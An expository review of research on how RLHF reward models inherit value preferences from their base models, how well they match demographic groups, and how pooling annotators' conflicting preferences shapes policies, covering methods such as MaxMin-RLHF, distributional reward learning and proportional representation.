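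The method, exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier study by Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A reward model reads text as tokens, which include words, fragments of words, emoji and pieces of code. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed, with about 128,000 entries for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. The researchers asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score. Because the method scores every token instead of a sample, it can't miss the highest- or lowest-scoring one-token answer. All the tokens answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary per-prompt constant doesn't affect their order.

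One study tested ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Two came from the same developer, who trained them on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave most of its highest scores to "love" in various spellings and to words such as "felicity" and "wonder". The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code.

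The ten models together are weaker evidence than this pair. When the base model was the only predictor, it was significantly associated with how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens, but its effect was small and not significant in a regression that also included RewardBench rank, developer and size. Reward models with the same base often have similar ranks and sizes, so comparing downloaded models can't cleanly separate these influences.

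### Identity terms and common words

The search also found low scores for some words for groups of people. "Homosexuals" was among the Llama-based model's lowest-scoring tokens, and "blacks" was near the bottom for the Gemma-based one. For a human baseline, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The site had collected about 1.8 million choices covering some 7,500 topics. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among visitors but 6,591st on average among the reward models.

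The researchers suspect that training against harmful responses is the cause. The names of groups often appear in hostile text, which labellers reject, so a reward model may learn to penalise the names themselves. The comparison with the website is rough because its visitors are not a representative sample and see pictures as well as words. A test of bias against one group would also need matched terms, such as "White people". If the explanation is right, this fault comes from the labellers' comparisons, and adding good responses that mention these groups could help correct it.

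Reward models also tended to score common English words higher. The effect was significant in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing ever, in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst". Pleasant words tend to be common, which explains part of this. After adjusting for emotional tone, the effect was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the base model, which has learned how often each word occurs.

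### Agency and communion

A reward model that had a general bias toward a word would score it highly whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues therefore wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They compared two categories of words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency covers pursuing individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion covers relationships with others ("friends", "family").

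In a test of ten leading reward models, six were built on Llama and four on Gemma. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were between 0.40 and 0.43. A d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher of two bell-shaped distributions exceeds a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time.

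The Llama-based models show a preference for agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found further differences with a dictionary of moral terms. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But when the question was about the worst thing, Llama-based models still ranked authority words higher, and Gemma-based models still ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher. The results for these three categories look more like a tendency to rank certain words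 highly than a difference in values.

Size could also explain some of the pattern, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited these preferences, the base models should show them too. Christian and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions and recorded the probability each gave to 82 nouns from the two categories. Llama ranked agency nouns higher, while Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the preferences again reversed for questions about the worst thing. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

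They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. The rearranged equation behind DPO gives the reward that would turn one given model into another:

implicit reward(x, y) = β · log(π_Llama(y | x) / π_Gemma(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

Nobody trained Llama from Gemma, so this reward is hypothetical. It is high for answers that Llama gives more often than Gemma does.

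In practice, the log ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. With p for Gemma's probability and q for Llama's, the score is

½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The invented numbers below show why the weighting matters.

| Answer | Gemma's probability | Llama's probability | Log ratio | Weighted score |
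|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| "Love" | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.1 | −0.44 |
| A code fragment | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.2 | 0.00000005 |

The weighted score shows which answers account for most of the visible difference between Gemma and Llama, though it is no longer the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. To check the score, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience". These words received the ten highest scores.

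In the comparison of real models on the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 shared tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them, and the gap generally grew with model size.

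This doesn't show how the preference gets into a reward model, which discards the layer that produces word probabilities and keeps only the internal representations beneath it. A log ratio can also behave differently from a trained reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting where both fit the training comparisons perfectly, the implicit reward (the log ratio) fails on tokens that never appeared as responses. The more direct test is to train reward models on different base models.

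### Training on identical comparisons

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data, settings and loss. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. They ran the token search every 1,000 training steps.

With the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the first of these checkpoints and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. The rankings of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through training, and further training on the same comparisons did not close the remaining gap.

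More comparisons helped, and their source made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 comparisons or more, but this may not be enough for other base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not narrow at all on the Skywork data, and some gap remained with 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

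Two reward models from another research group, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed substantially after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The group's training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and may also preserve that model's preferences.

These experiments are the best evidence that the base model causes the difference, because nothing else varied within each pair. But the models were small, and there seems to have been only one run per setting. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Full training might overwrite more of what the base model learned.

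### Two routes into the policy

Christian and colleagues did not use these reward models to train policies. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about trained policies in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on one of two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO, which made eight combinations. They then described situations such as a friend asking how a cake tasted, stated the speaker's real opinion in stars, and had the policy choose a reply, such as "not amazing". From these choices, they estimated how much weight each policy gave to being informative and to being kind.

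The Qwen policies gave more weight to being informative than the Llama policies with every dataset and training method tested. The choice of dataset shifted both families but did not make them converge. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, so the difference in those runs must have come from the models the policies started from.

A base model can affect the trained policy twice, through the reward model and through the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers "freedom" three times as often as "love", and a reward model built on the same base scores "freedom" 0.2 points higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the reward difference multiplies the odds of "freedom" over "love" by about 7.4, so the trained policy answers "freedom" about 22 times as often. A reward model from another family might offset the reference model's tendency. But developers have a practical reason to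 use the same base for both, since Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch can make a reward model less useful in PPO.

### Whose opinions a reward model matches

Single words show what a reward model favours, but not which people share its preferences. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle compared seven reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups to 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. The reward model scored every possible answer c to a question q, and Elle converted the scores into shares:

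share of answer c = exp(r(q, c)) / sum of exp(r) over all answers to q.

These shares play the part of the reward model's opinion. Elle compared them with the shares of a group's members who chose each answer:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance).

When the answers have an order, such as from "very good" to "very bad", the distance is the average number of steps the shares have to move to match. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four answers, and the reward model's shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The shares have to move one step on average, and the largest possible distance is three steps, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

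The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group. On PRISM, the international dataset that Li and colleagues also used, the reward models' alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the reward models largely agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the US surveys. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly. Their rankings agreed much more for income groups (0.91) than for ethnic groups (0.30).

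Part of this pattern may come from the measure. The scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, and if the scores barely differ, every answer gets nearly the same share. The model then appears to match any group whose members are divided. On a yes-or-no question, equal shares have an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45, but only 0.60 with one that splits 90 to 10. Groups at the political extremes may fit poorly only because their members agree with each other more. Repeating the calculation with equal shares for every answer would show how much of the pattern comes from the measure.

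### Stereotypes

Elle also tested the reward models on two benchmarks for stereotypes, where some answers are clearly worse than others. One was BBQ, the set of questions about people from different social groups that Choi and colleagues used. The reward model Beaver never chose the "can't tell" answer. On questions where the text identified the right person, it was correct only 45% of the time and chose the stereotyped person 55% of the time. But two reward models built on the Pythia language models often preferred the "can't tell" answer.

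The other benchmark, StereoSet, offers three continuations of a sentence: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is unrelated. UltraRM, which was among the most accurate models on BBQ, preferred the stereotyped continuation for every type of group. Three weaker models chose the irrelevant continuation about as often as the other two, so their lack of a preference for stereotypes is not evidence of fairness.

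### Steering a reward model with a prompt

If a reward model matches some groups poorly, a developer might try specifying in the prompt whose preferences to apply. Elle tried three kinds of prompt for 12 traits, such as age, income and religion. The first was a short self-description ("I was born as a female"), the second instructed the reward model to answer as a member of the group, and the third gave the trait as a survey question with its answer.

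The prompts hardly changed alignment, with effect sizes of 0.09, 0.15 and 0.06. Most reward models matched the target group better without a prompt. On StereoSet, the prompts made Beaver and another reward model more likely to favour stereotypes, and a DeBERTa-based one less likely.

The training data may explain why. A reward model learns to use a detail in the prompt only if people's choices depended on it. Few comparisons state the user's age or religion, and fewer still show how people of different ages or religions would choose between the same two answers. The reward model therefore has little data on what each group prefers.

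Chat models respond to some instructions much more readily than the reward models Elle tested did. When Murthy and colleagues told leading chat models to be informative or to make someone feel good, the models' choices shifted more than people's do under similar instructions. An AI judge might therefore be easier to steer. But following a stated goal is simpler than predicting a group's opinions, so this would need to be tested separately.

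### One-word answers and older models

A reward model that ranks "freedom" above "love" as a one-word answer may not prefer advice that puts independence before family. The reasons, facts or tone in a longer answer could affect its score more than the value it expresses. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences of several tokens, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The results resembled the one-word answers, with "LOVE" and "LIFE" again among the highest-scoring. But these searches seem to have used only a Gemma-based reward model, so they don't show that the difference between model families carries over to longer text. Many of the highest-scoring sequences were also ungrammatical strings that a policy would be unlikely to write.

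Automated searches over complete responses could fill this gap. MATS, a research training programme, describes one that looks for biases in reward models and refines its candidates over several rounds. Its designers tested the search on reward models in which they had planted biases.

The base models, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, are also old by the standards of late 2026. They date from 2024, as do most of Elle's measurements. Newer families may have different preferences, and "freedom" and "love" may no longer separate them. But older bases remain in use. Skywork Llama, which Fein and colleagues tested, has a Llama 3.1 base, and only one of the five reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) has a base outside the Llama and Mistral families. Comparing Skywork Llama with its Qwen3-based counterparts would directly test a newer family.

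### What more comparisons and more models can change

More preference data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but the content of the data probably matters too. A reward model learns almost nothing about a value from a pair in which the chosen and rejected responses both express it.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen and rejected responses in two popular preference datasets took similar stances on topics such as immigration and differed mainly in style. Training on these data barely changed a policy's stances, which came largely from earlier supervised fine-tuning.

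Bhatia and colleagues then generated about 9,500 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with DPO strongly reinforced a stance the policy already leaned towards, but moved the policy only partway towards a stance it rarely took. PPO had almost no effect, probably because of the KL penalty, since a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. So even if suitable comparisons correct the reward model, the policy may keep its old values.

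Adding more comparisons of the usual kind is therefore an inefficient remedy. Rebalancing them between groups of labellers has the same weakness, because labellers from a neglected group can only express a preference between communion and agency if they see responses that differ in these values. A fairness constraint such as FARO's also acts only on the comparisons in the data, so scores for other responses can still follow the base model. Better comparisons would pair responses that differ in the value but match in quality and style. The developer could also learn from them what the labellers want, and so find out which reward models misrepresent the labellers. A gap between two reward models shows only that at least one of them does.

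An ensemble built on a single base model is unlikely to reveal an inherited value, because its members will tend to share it. Even the separately pretrained members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles learned from the same text. Combining model families would reveal disagreements such as the one between Llama and Gemma, but not preferences that the families share. An ensemble of Gemma and Qwen, for example, would not reveal that both lean towards communion.

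A developer who combines reward models from different families also has to rescale their scores. In the 2025 token search, the standard deviation of the scores was about 3.5 points for one Gemma-based reward model and less than 0.04 for a Llama-based one, so the Llama-based model would have almost no effect on a plain average. Even after rescaling, the average is a compromise between the base models' values, which may not match what the labellers prefer.

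## One reward for annotators who disagree

Better comparisons can help a reward model learn what labellers want, but labellers often want different things. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% among trained labellers in two earlier projects. A standard reward model has no information about who made each choice, so it has to fit all the choices with a single set of scores.

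Suppose 70% of annotators choose answer A over answer B nine times out of ten, and the other 30% choose B nine times out of ten. If the developer pools their comparisons, the share in which A wins is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a reward gap of log(0.66/0.34), which also happens to be about 0.66.

Pooling has already lost information. The data would lead to the same reward gap and the same policy if every annotator chose A 66% of the time, with no minority at all, or if 66% of annotators always chose A and 34% always chose B. Separate reward models for the two groups in the example would have gaps of 2.2 in opposite directions, which can't be recovered from the single gap of 0.66.

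### How optimisation enlarges a majority

The table gives the share of responses in which the trained policy picks A under the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, for two reference models.

| KL penalty β | Reference picks A 50% of the time | Reference picks A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

When the reference model picks A and B equally often and β = 1, the policy picks A exactly as often as the annotators did. At β = 0.1, it almost never picks B. The reward model is the same in every row, so optimisation alone turned a two-thirds preference for A into near certainty.

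Xiao and colleagues showed that, even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, the policy generally reproduces those preferences only if the weight of the KL penalty, β, is 1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability. Without the penalty, the policy always gives the majority's answer, even if the preference is only 51 to 49.

When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt, the reference model usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because longer responses are less probable. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were much less extreme.

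Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x).

The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so it picks A 66% of the time regardless of the reference model. Applying the new term to every response made one small model produce gibberish, because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model scores them unreliably. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. At β = 1, this reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

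Preference matching doesn't recover what pooling lost, since the minority in the example still gets A 66% of the time. It also matches individual responses rather than opinions, so if the policy can phrase A in ten equally good ways and B in only one, it will express A about 95% of the time.

### The impossibility result

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short for some groups. The alignment gap is how much lower this policy scores than one trained on a group's own reward, where the score is the group's reward minus the KL penalty.

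The proof starts from the pooled preference, which is an average of the groups' preferences weighted by their size. In the example, the pooled figure of 0.66 is 0.24 below the majority's 0.9 and 0.56 above the minority's 0.1. With two groups, this error is always

ε(1 − η),

where ε is the difference between the groups' preferences (here 0.8) and η is the group's share of the annotators. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore have the largest errors. Under the theorem's assumptions, an error in predicted preferences implies an error in the reward, which in turn implies an alignment gap.

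A group's alignment gap equals β times the KL divergence of the pooled policy from the group's own policy. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the gap is 0.21 for the majority and 0.91 for the minority. At β = 0.1, the majority's gap falls to 0.002, while the minority's rises to 2.2, which is the full difference in reward between the minority's preferred answer and the other one.

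The theorem assumes that the reward is a linear function of bounded features, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the exact optimum. With more than two groups, it applies only to a group that differs more from some other group than any of the remaining groups do. The published bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), but the proof outline uses the squared reward error, so the general conclusion seems more reliable than the exact formula.

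"Impossibility" here means that one policy cannot fully satisfy every group. If two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, no method that produces a single policy can give both what they want, however many reward models it uses. It can only change how the loss is divided between them.

### A separate reward for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, divides the loss between groups in favour of the worst-off group. The groups don't have to be identified in advance, but the developer has to choose the number of groups and know which comparisons came from the same person.

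1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it, and repeat the assignment until it settles.
4. Train the policy with PPO. At each step, find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, and update the policy to raise that group's reward.

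In the 70/30 example, if both groups' scores are centred on zero, the result is an even split between A and B. At β = 1, each group then has an alignment gap of 0.51. The minority does better than under pooling, but the average gap over all annotators rises from 0.42 to 0.51. The split would still be even if the minority were 1% of the annotators, because the method ignores group size.

Comparisons don't fully determine which group is worst off, because they leave an arbitrary constant in each group's scores for each prompt. If the majority's scores were all 3 points higher, the minority would always have the lower reward, and the method would train the policy to give only the minority's answer. The outcome depends on how the developer aligns the groups' scales.

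The original experiments used old models. In one, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A GPT-2 policy trained on a pooled reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences are compatible, so this problem is easier than one where a policy cannot satisfy both groups.

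Chakraborty and colleagues ran a larger test with the 7-billion-parameter Tulu2 model and used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Across three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF's responses beat the base model's 56–60% of the time by the minority's standards. Responses from training with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data beat the base model's 45–46% of the time.

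That comparison probably overstates MaxMin-RLHF's advantage, because the method seems to have learned from evenly divided annotators. A single reward trained on an even division reached 52–54%. The remaining lead of 2 to 8 points is weak evidence because it comes from only 50 test prompts.

### When the minority is small

A separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF's results for the two groups became comparable only once the minority reached roughly 20%. It protected the minority least when the minority was smallest, which is also when pooling harms it most.

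Their repair assumes that groups share some preferences. Each group's reward model has the parameters

θ_group = B · w_group.

All groups share a layer B, whose columns represent traits such as brevity or correctness. Each group has its own short list of weights, w_group, which determines how much it values each trait. Everyone's comparisons help train B, so the bound on the reward's error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset rather than the group's share. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the part of the bound that depends on sample size is about ten times smaller than it would be with the group's comparisons alone. The policy is then trained for the worst-off group, as in MaxMin-RLHF.

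Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews and school arithmetic. In the arithmetic task, the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority mainly wanted detailed step-by-step ones. Both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the policy's average score by the minority's standards. A policy trained on the true rewards scored about 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on arithmetic.

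| Minority share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared layer | Arithmetic, separate rewards | Arithmetic, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared layer helped at every minority share on reviews, where both groups valued brevity. On arithmetic it helped only for minorities of up to 10%, and separate rewards did better at 15% and 20%. This is plausible, since the groups had less in common and the larger minorities had enough data of their own. But some arithmetic results don't fit the theory. Separate rewards did better with a minority of 1% than with one of 5%, and the shared layer did slightly worse as the minority grew. Differences between training runs may explain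 part of this.

### Comparing rewards with each group's past rewards

A policy that is given information about the user doesn't have to compromise, because it can answer A to one person and B to another. Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple argue in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) that GRPO is badly suited to training such a policy. Some users' preferences are easier to satisfy, so their rewards are usually higher. GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't take into account whether a reward is good or bad for that kind of user. The researchers argue that training then favours the dominant preferences.

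Their method, Personalized GRPO, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each group of users:

advantage = (reward − group's past mean) / group's past standard deviation.

Suppose a group's past rewards have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and three new responses to one prompt earn 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. GRPO gives them advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, which exaggerates small differences. Personalized GRPO gives 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, all positive because the three rewards exceed the group's past mean. This raises the average advantage from 0 to 1, but the shift is the same for every response to the prompt, and such shifts cancel out over many samples. Personalized GRPO probably has a more lasting effect by preventing strong updates from prompts with nearly equal responses.

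Wang and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, where the policy had to pick the next film a user would watch. The method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 71.9% to 75.7%. It also slightly narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters of users, grouped by profile, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. Variational Preference Learning, another personalisation method, reached 75.3% accuracy but widened the gap to 23.2 points.

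The benefit disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to clusters at random, so the method needs meaningful clusters. Their rewards came from correct answers and similarity to reference texts, not from a learned reward model. A learned reward includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt. GRPO removes this constant, but Personalized GRPO compares rewards across prompts, so the constants would add noise.

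### Pooling without a majority

When annotators' preferences conflict, a reward model can predict one group's choices better than another's even if the groups are the same size. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 annotators who made 971 comparisons. A third of them preferred concise answers, a third detailed answers and a third technical ones. A simple reward model trained on all the comparisons predicted 56.2% of one group's choices but only 41.2% and 40.3% of the other two groups'.

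The researchers then clustered the annotators by the responses they preferred and trained a reward model for each cluster. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Accuracy for the two groups that had been predicted worst rose by 28 and 33 points.

Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-predicted group the majority and the others minorities, but each group had 20 annotators. The experiment therefore shows that equal numbers don't guarantee equally good predictions, but it can't show that larger groups dominate. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because they tested on about 80 comparisons per group, so each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The pooled model was also a weak baseline, since it did worse than guessing. They did not train a policy.

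### Reward learning as a Borda count

With two answers, the pooled reward favours whichever wins more comparisons, but with three or more, it ranks them by Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for choices that depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the annotator is. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

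Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of annotators prefer A to every other answer. Without C in the comparisons, A would get the highest reward. So the reward's ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer includes, even one like C that everyone considers worse than B.

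This rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such strategic labelling among the failures to expect from Borda-like pooling. Averaging can also weaken a large group's strong preference, as it does for the 60% here, or remove a rare but important one.

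These results depend on how developers collect and fit the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if only one evaluator labels each comparison. Developers can also choose a different loss. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du designed losses that approximate other voting rules, including Copeland's, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats by a majority. In the example, Copeland's rule would choose A.

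A Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information reduces the benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and increases it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average effect is +1.2 points, but answers that include the information lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour answers without it.

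If the 20% gained only 2 points, the average effect would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. For this reason, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The fitted reward does rank answers by average benefit if people's differences act like independent, identically distributed noise across answers. The grant example violates this condition because the low-income students' benefit is much larger than anyone else's loss.

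### Learning a distribution of rewards

To detect hidden disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. The spread represents disagreement, not a shortage of data, so it doesn't disappear as the dataset grows.

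The test used Anthropic's comparison data, where annotators had judged one part for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. In the mean-and-deviation version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness data, 77% after training on the harmlessness data and 53% after training on both. The drop revealed the conflict between the two standards without any labels showing which one the annotators had used.

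The next test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The cautious versions rate each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, which penalises responses whose scores vary widely.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
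| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious rule. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The rule suits this problem because a response that is helpful but harmful should lose, but it would be wrong for the grant. Even with a perfectly accurate distribution, the bottom 1% point for including the information is −1, while leaving it out scores 0, so the cautious rule also leaves it out. The distribution can show a developer that annotators disagree, but someone still has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

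### Whose preferences should count

The table applies four rules common in this debate to the 70/30 example, assuming both groups care equally and there is no KL penalty.

| Rule | Policy picks A | Majority gets its preferred answer | Minority gets its preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Proportional representation | 70% | 70% | 30% |
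| A separate model for each user | depends on the user | 100% | 100% |

**Average welfare** has the longest tradition. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that widely accepted axioms justify adding up users' benefits, which fits RLHF's use of a single reward. This rule can favour a minority that cares more. If the minority in the example cared three times as much as the majority, the policy should always pick B. But choices alone don't show how much people care, so *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) judges training methods by how far they can fall short of the best average welfare.

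The case for prioritizing the worst-off group is that many small gains shouldn't outweigh a serious loss to a few people. Chakraborty and colleagues take this principle from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice. Critics can point out that a very small group may then determine half or more of the answers. Dividing people differently also changes who counts as worst off.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend proportional representation in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. If support for two answers is almost equal, a tiny shift in opinion can switch an unpenalised policy completely from one answer to the other, while a proportional policy would barely change. The purest form of proportional representation picks an annotator at random and gives that person's favourite answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this method as its main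 example of a rule under which nobody gains by misreporting preferences.

Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to apply that rule exactly. If half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the annotators' favourite in the second.

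Kim and colleagues instead calculate the largest share of annotators who could favour each answer over all others, and make the policy's probabilities proportional to these limits. In a test with rankings of 20 films, ordinary RLHF's recommendations beat a random film 78% of the time, but it never recommended some films that had supporters. The proportional method's recommendations beat a random film 60% of the time, and every film's share of recommendations was on average at least about half its share of supporters. Kim and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee any degree of proportionality while always choosing an answer that beats all others by a majority.

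Proportionality suits matters of taste better than matters of fact. If 30% of annotators believe something false, a proportional policy would repeat it 30% of the time. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, would rule out some preferences before combining the rest. A policy that matches the proportions of annotators' first choices also never produces a compromise that everyone ranks second.

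A separate model for each user removes the conflict when an answer affects only that user, but some answers affect other people too. The chatbot could mention the grant only to low-income students, though it would need to know or infer each user's income. Wang and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce users' existing views and help bad actors target misinformation. They recommend letting users see and change their assigned group, or opt out.

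### Whether more data would help

In the 70/30 example, the reward model does what it was trained to do and correctly predicts that A wins 66% of comparisons. More comparisons from the same annotators would only make this estimate more precise, with the standard error falling from about 5 percentage points at 100 comparisons to about half a point at 10,000. The policy at β = 0.1 would still almost always pick A. The minority rarely gets the answer it prefers because the developer chose to pool the comparisons and optimise the result strongly.

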